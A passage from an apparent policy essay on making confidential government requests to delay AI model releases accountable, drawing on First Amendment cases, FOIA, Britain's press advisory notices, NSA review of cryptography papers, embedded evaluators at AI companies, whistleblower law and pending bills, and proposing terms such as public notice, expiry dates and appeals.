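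These cases offer AI companies limited help. If officials delayed a model's release until its answers about the president became more flattering, the developer would have a strong claim. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing a model is protected speech, and a request to delay one because it can break into computers is mainly about what the model can do. Such a request looks more like a 1962 episode Lakier mentions, in which President Kennedy was accused of using the prospect of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to keep steel companies from raising prices.

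A customer who waited 12 days for GPT-5.6 would have better evidence than the *Murthy* plaintiffs that the government caused the harm, because Altman wrote publicly that the government's request had changed the launch. She would still have to show that the request was unlawful and that another delay was likely.

### Asking for the documents

Anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. One of its exemptions covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency obtained from outside the government. Many courts used to ask whether disclosure would substantially harm the company's competitive position, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Business information now qualifies if its owner normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to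 keep it private too.

An AI developer's test results and customer lists will often meet this standard, but a procedure written by officials should not, because no company supplied it. This may be why the government cited national security and internal deliberations, among other grounds, when it refused in October to release the review framework.

Even a successful request can take years, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Bradley and his colleagues sent their requests between December 2020 and April 2021, and some departments still had documents to send them in May 2023.

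### Two voluntary systems with public rules

Officials can publish the rules of a voluntary arrangement while keeping discussions under it confidential. In Britain, a committee of officials and journalists advises editors on stories that might damage national security, under a system that dates from 1912. Anyone can read its five standing notices, which list sensitive subjects such as military plans and the identities of people in secret work. An editor can ask the committee's secretary for advice, and their conversation stays confidential. The editor then decides what to publish and faces no penalty for ignoring the advice, although official secrets laws still apply.

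The best-known dispute began in February 1967, when the *Daily Express* reported that the British authorities were routinely collecting private telegrams, a practice much like SHAMROCK. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, accused the paper of breaching two notices. An inquiry under Lord Radcliffe compared the story with the notices and found no breach, but Wilson rejected its conclusion. In 2013 the *Guardian* did not consult the secretary before publishing its first story from the documents Edward Snowden leaked, but it sought advice on later ones.

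Nobody can calculate how often editors follow the advice, because there is no public record when an editor quietly changes a story. But because the notices were written down, Radcliffe could use them to judge the prime minister's accusation. If officials accused an AI company of breaching the August framework, nobody outside the government could check the claim in this way.

The National Security Agency tried a similar arrangement with American cryptographers. In the late 1970s its director, Bobby Inman, worried that academics would publish methods that helped foreign governments protect their messages, and raised the possibility of legal restrictions. In February 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send papers to the agency before publication, and the agency would request any changes and explain them as far as it could.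 If an author and the agency disagreed, a five-member committee could give an opinion, but the author would be free to publish regardless. The agency would choose two of the members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from nominees of the National Academy of Sciences.

One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought such restraints would damage research that civilians needed to protect their own data. The agency seems to have objected to few of the papers it received. But in 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption software by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. Xerox agreed, but copies were already circulating among reviewers. John Gilmore, a programmer who had made no promise to withhold the paper, obtained a copy and put it on the internet.

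Published rules do not remove official pressure. The possibility of a law put pressure on the cryptographers, as export controls do on companies in the AI reviews. But the cryptographers knew who would settle a disagreement and that they could still say no.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Editors and cryptographers could read the material they were asked to hold back, but outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees'. The company cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

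In November, OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, can demand records by law, and can't be sent away by the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. OpenAI's power to ask for delays also matters, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model is released.

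A safety evaluator's job doesn't include examining a company's dealings with officials. An evaluator might still learn that the government had asked the company to hold back or change a model, but the company could argue that the request was confidential. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing the number of redactions, the general reason for each and the length of any delay. Readers would then know that something was missing, and the company would reveal little about its model.

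### Staff who speak up

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to answer their questions. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three deny this and say OpenAI put its own interests above safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers worried that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

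Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something that the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against its critics. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules and how OpenAI had handled earlier breaches. OpenAI's agreement with METR five weeks later may show either that the company never objected to METR's involvement or that it wanted to repair the damage.

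The California law that took effect in January 2026 gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the gravest risks at frontier developers. They may report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who can investigate. The law does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so employees who make them may have to rely on other laws or on the company's own policy. A developer could fix this by promising, in its contract with an evaluator, not to punish employees who report to the evaluator in good faith. The promise would make it harder to discipline careless employees, though the company could limit it to reports sent through a secure channel.

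### Bills before Congress

Evaluators' contracts put no limits on the government. Existing statutes give officials considerable power over AI, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that these statutes could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing models. A legal duty does not guarantee openness either. By late January 2024, the Commerce Department had started requiring developers to report safety test results under the Defense Production Act, but it published no rules or further details for months. Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025.

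After the shutdown of Fable 5, Rozenshtein argued that Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, but would require disclosure, let the developer challenge the decision in court and perhaps let Congress overturn it. In August the Center described two new bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems, but Congress has passed neither.

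Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite that wording.

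If that rule had governed the June dispute, Lutnick would have had to convince a judge before Anthropic lost the use of its models. The rule would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but "imminent" is a demanding standard for a danger that may become clear only after release. Anthropic circulated the draft privately, but Congress would have to publish a bill before passing it.

### Terms for one confidential agreement

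Officials and companies could make a single confidential agreement more accountable without waiting for a new law. Suppose a developer finds that its next model can break into software that many hospitals use. It agrees with the Commerce Department to hold the model back while the software's makers repair the flaw. They have good reason to hide the flaw, but much less reason to hide the agreement. They could include these terms:

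| Term | What the agreement would require | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Within three days, the department announces that a developer has agreed to delay a model, without describing the flaw | Attackers learn that there is something to look for, and rivals may guess which developer it is |
| Named official | One official signs the agreement, keeps the full text and answers for it | The official attracts lobbying and blame, and may become too cautious |
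| Notice to a committee | The chair and senior minority member of one committee in each house get the text within 15 days, with any side letter or oral promise | More people can leak it, and legislators who object cannot say why in public |
| Expiry date | The agreement ends after 90 days unless both sides renew it in writing | The repair may take longer, and either side can use the deadline to bargain |
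| Delayed publication | The department publishes the text 120 days after the agreement ends, without details of any unrepaired flaw | Companies may be less frank, and somebody has to prepare the public version |
| Appeal | The developer can ask an independent panel with security clearances to rule within ten working days, and can then go to court | The panel needs expert staff, and a wrong decision could expose hospitals |

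Missing a deadline should have a consequence. Under the State Department's rules, which Bradley reprints, a non-binding agreement keeps its status even if officials fail to report it, and GAO found that they were often late. The hospital agreement could instead lapse if the department did not notify the committees within five days of a reminder. A clerical mistake might then end a useful restraint, though the developer could still choose to hold the model back.

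Officials might also avoid the terms by phoning the company and writing nothing down. Bradley and colleagues considered a similar risk for foreign agreements and thought it modest, because agencies want a written text that their successors can use. That reason applies less to a two-week delay, which may be over before anyone needs a written record. The terms should therefore cover oral requests and require the named official to record each one within two days. This would take officials some time and make some of them less willing to call.

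An expiry date is a stronger check than a right to withdraw, because the agreement ends unless the parties renew it. In Bradley and his colleagues' database, 84 per cent of the expressly non-binding agreements had a clause on termination or withdrawal, but somebody has to decide to use such a clause. The telegraph companies could have left SHAMROCK at any time, but nothing made them reconsider it.

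The hardest choice is whether the developer may release the model during an appeal. If each day's delay costs the developer $2 million, a two-week appeal costs it $28 million even if it wins. But releasing the model in the meantime could defeat the agreement's purpose before the panel has read the evidence. It seems better to hold the model back but end the delay automatically if the panel misses its deadline. The government could also compensate a developer that wins. Taxpayers would then pay up to $28 million in this example, which would give officials a reason to request only delays they could defend.
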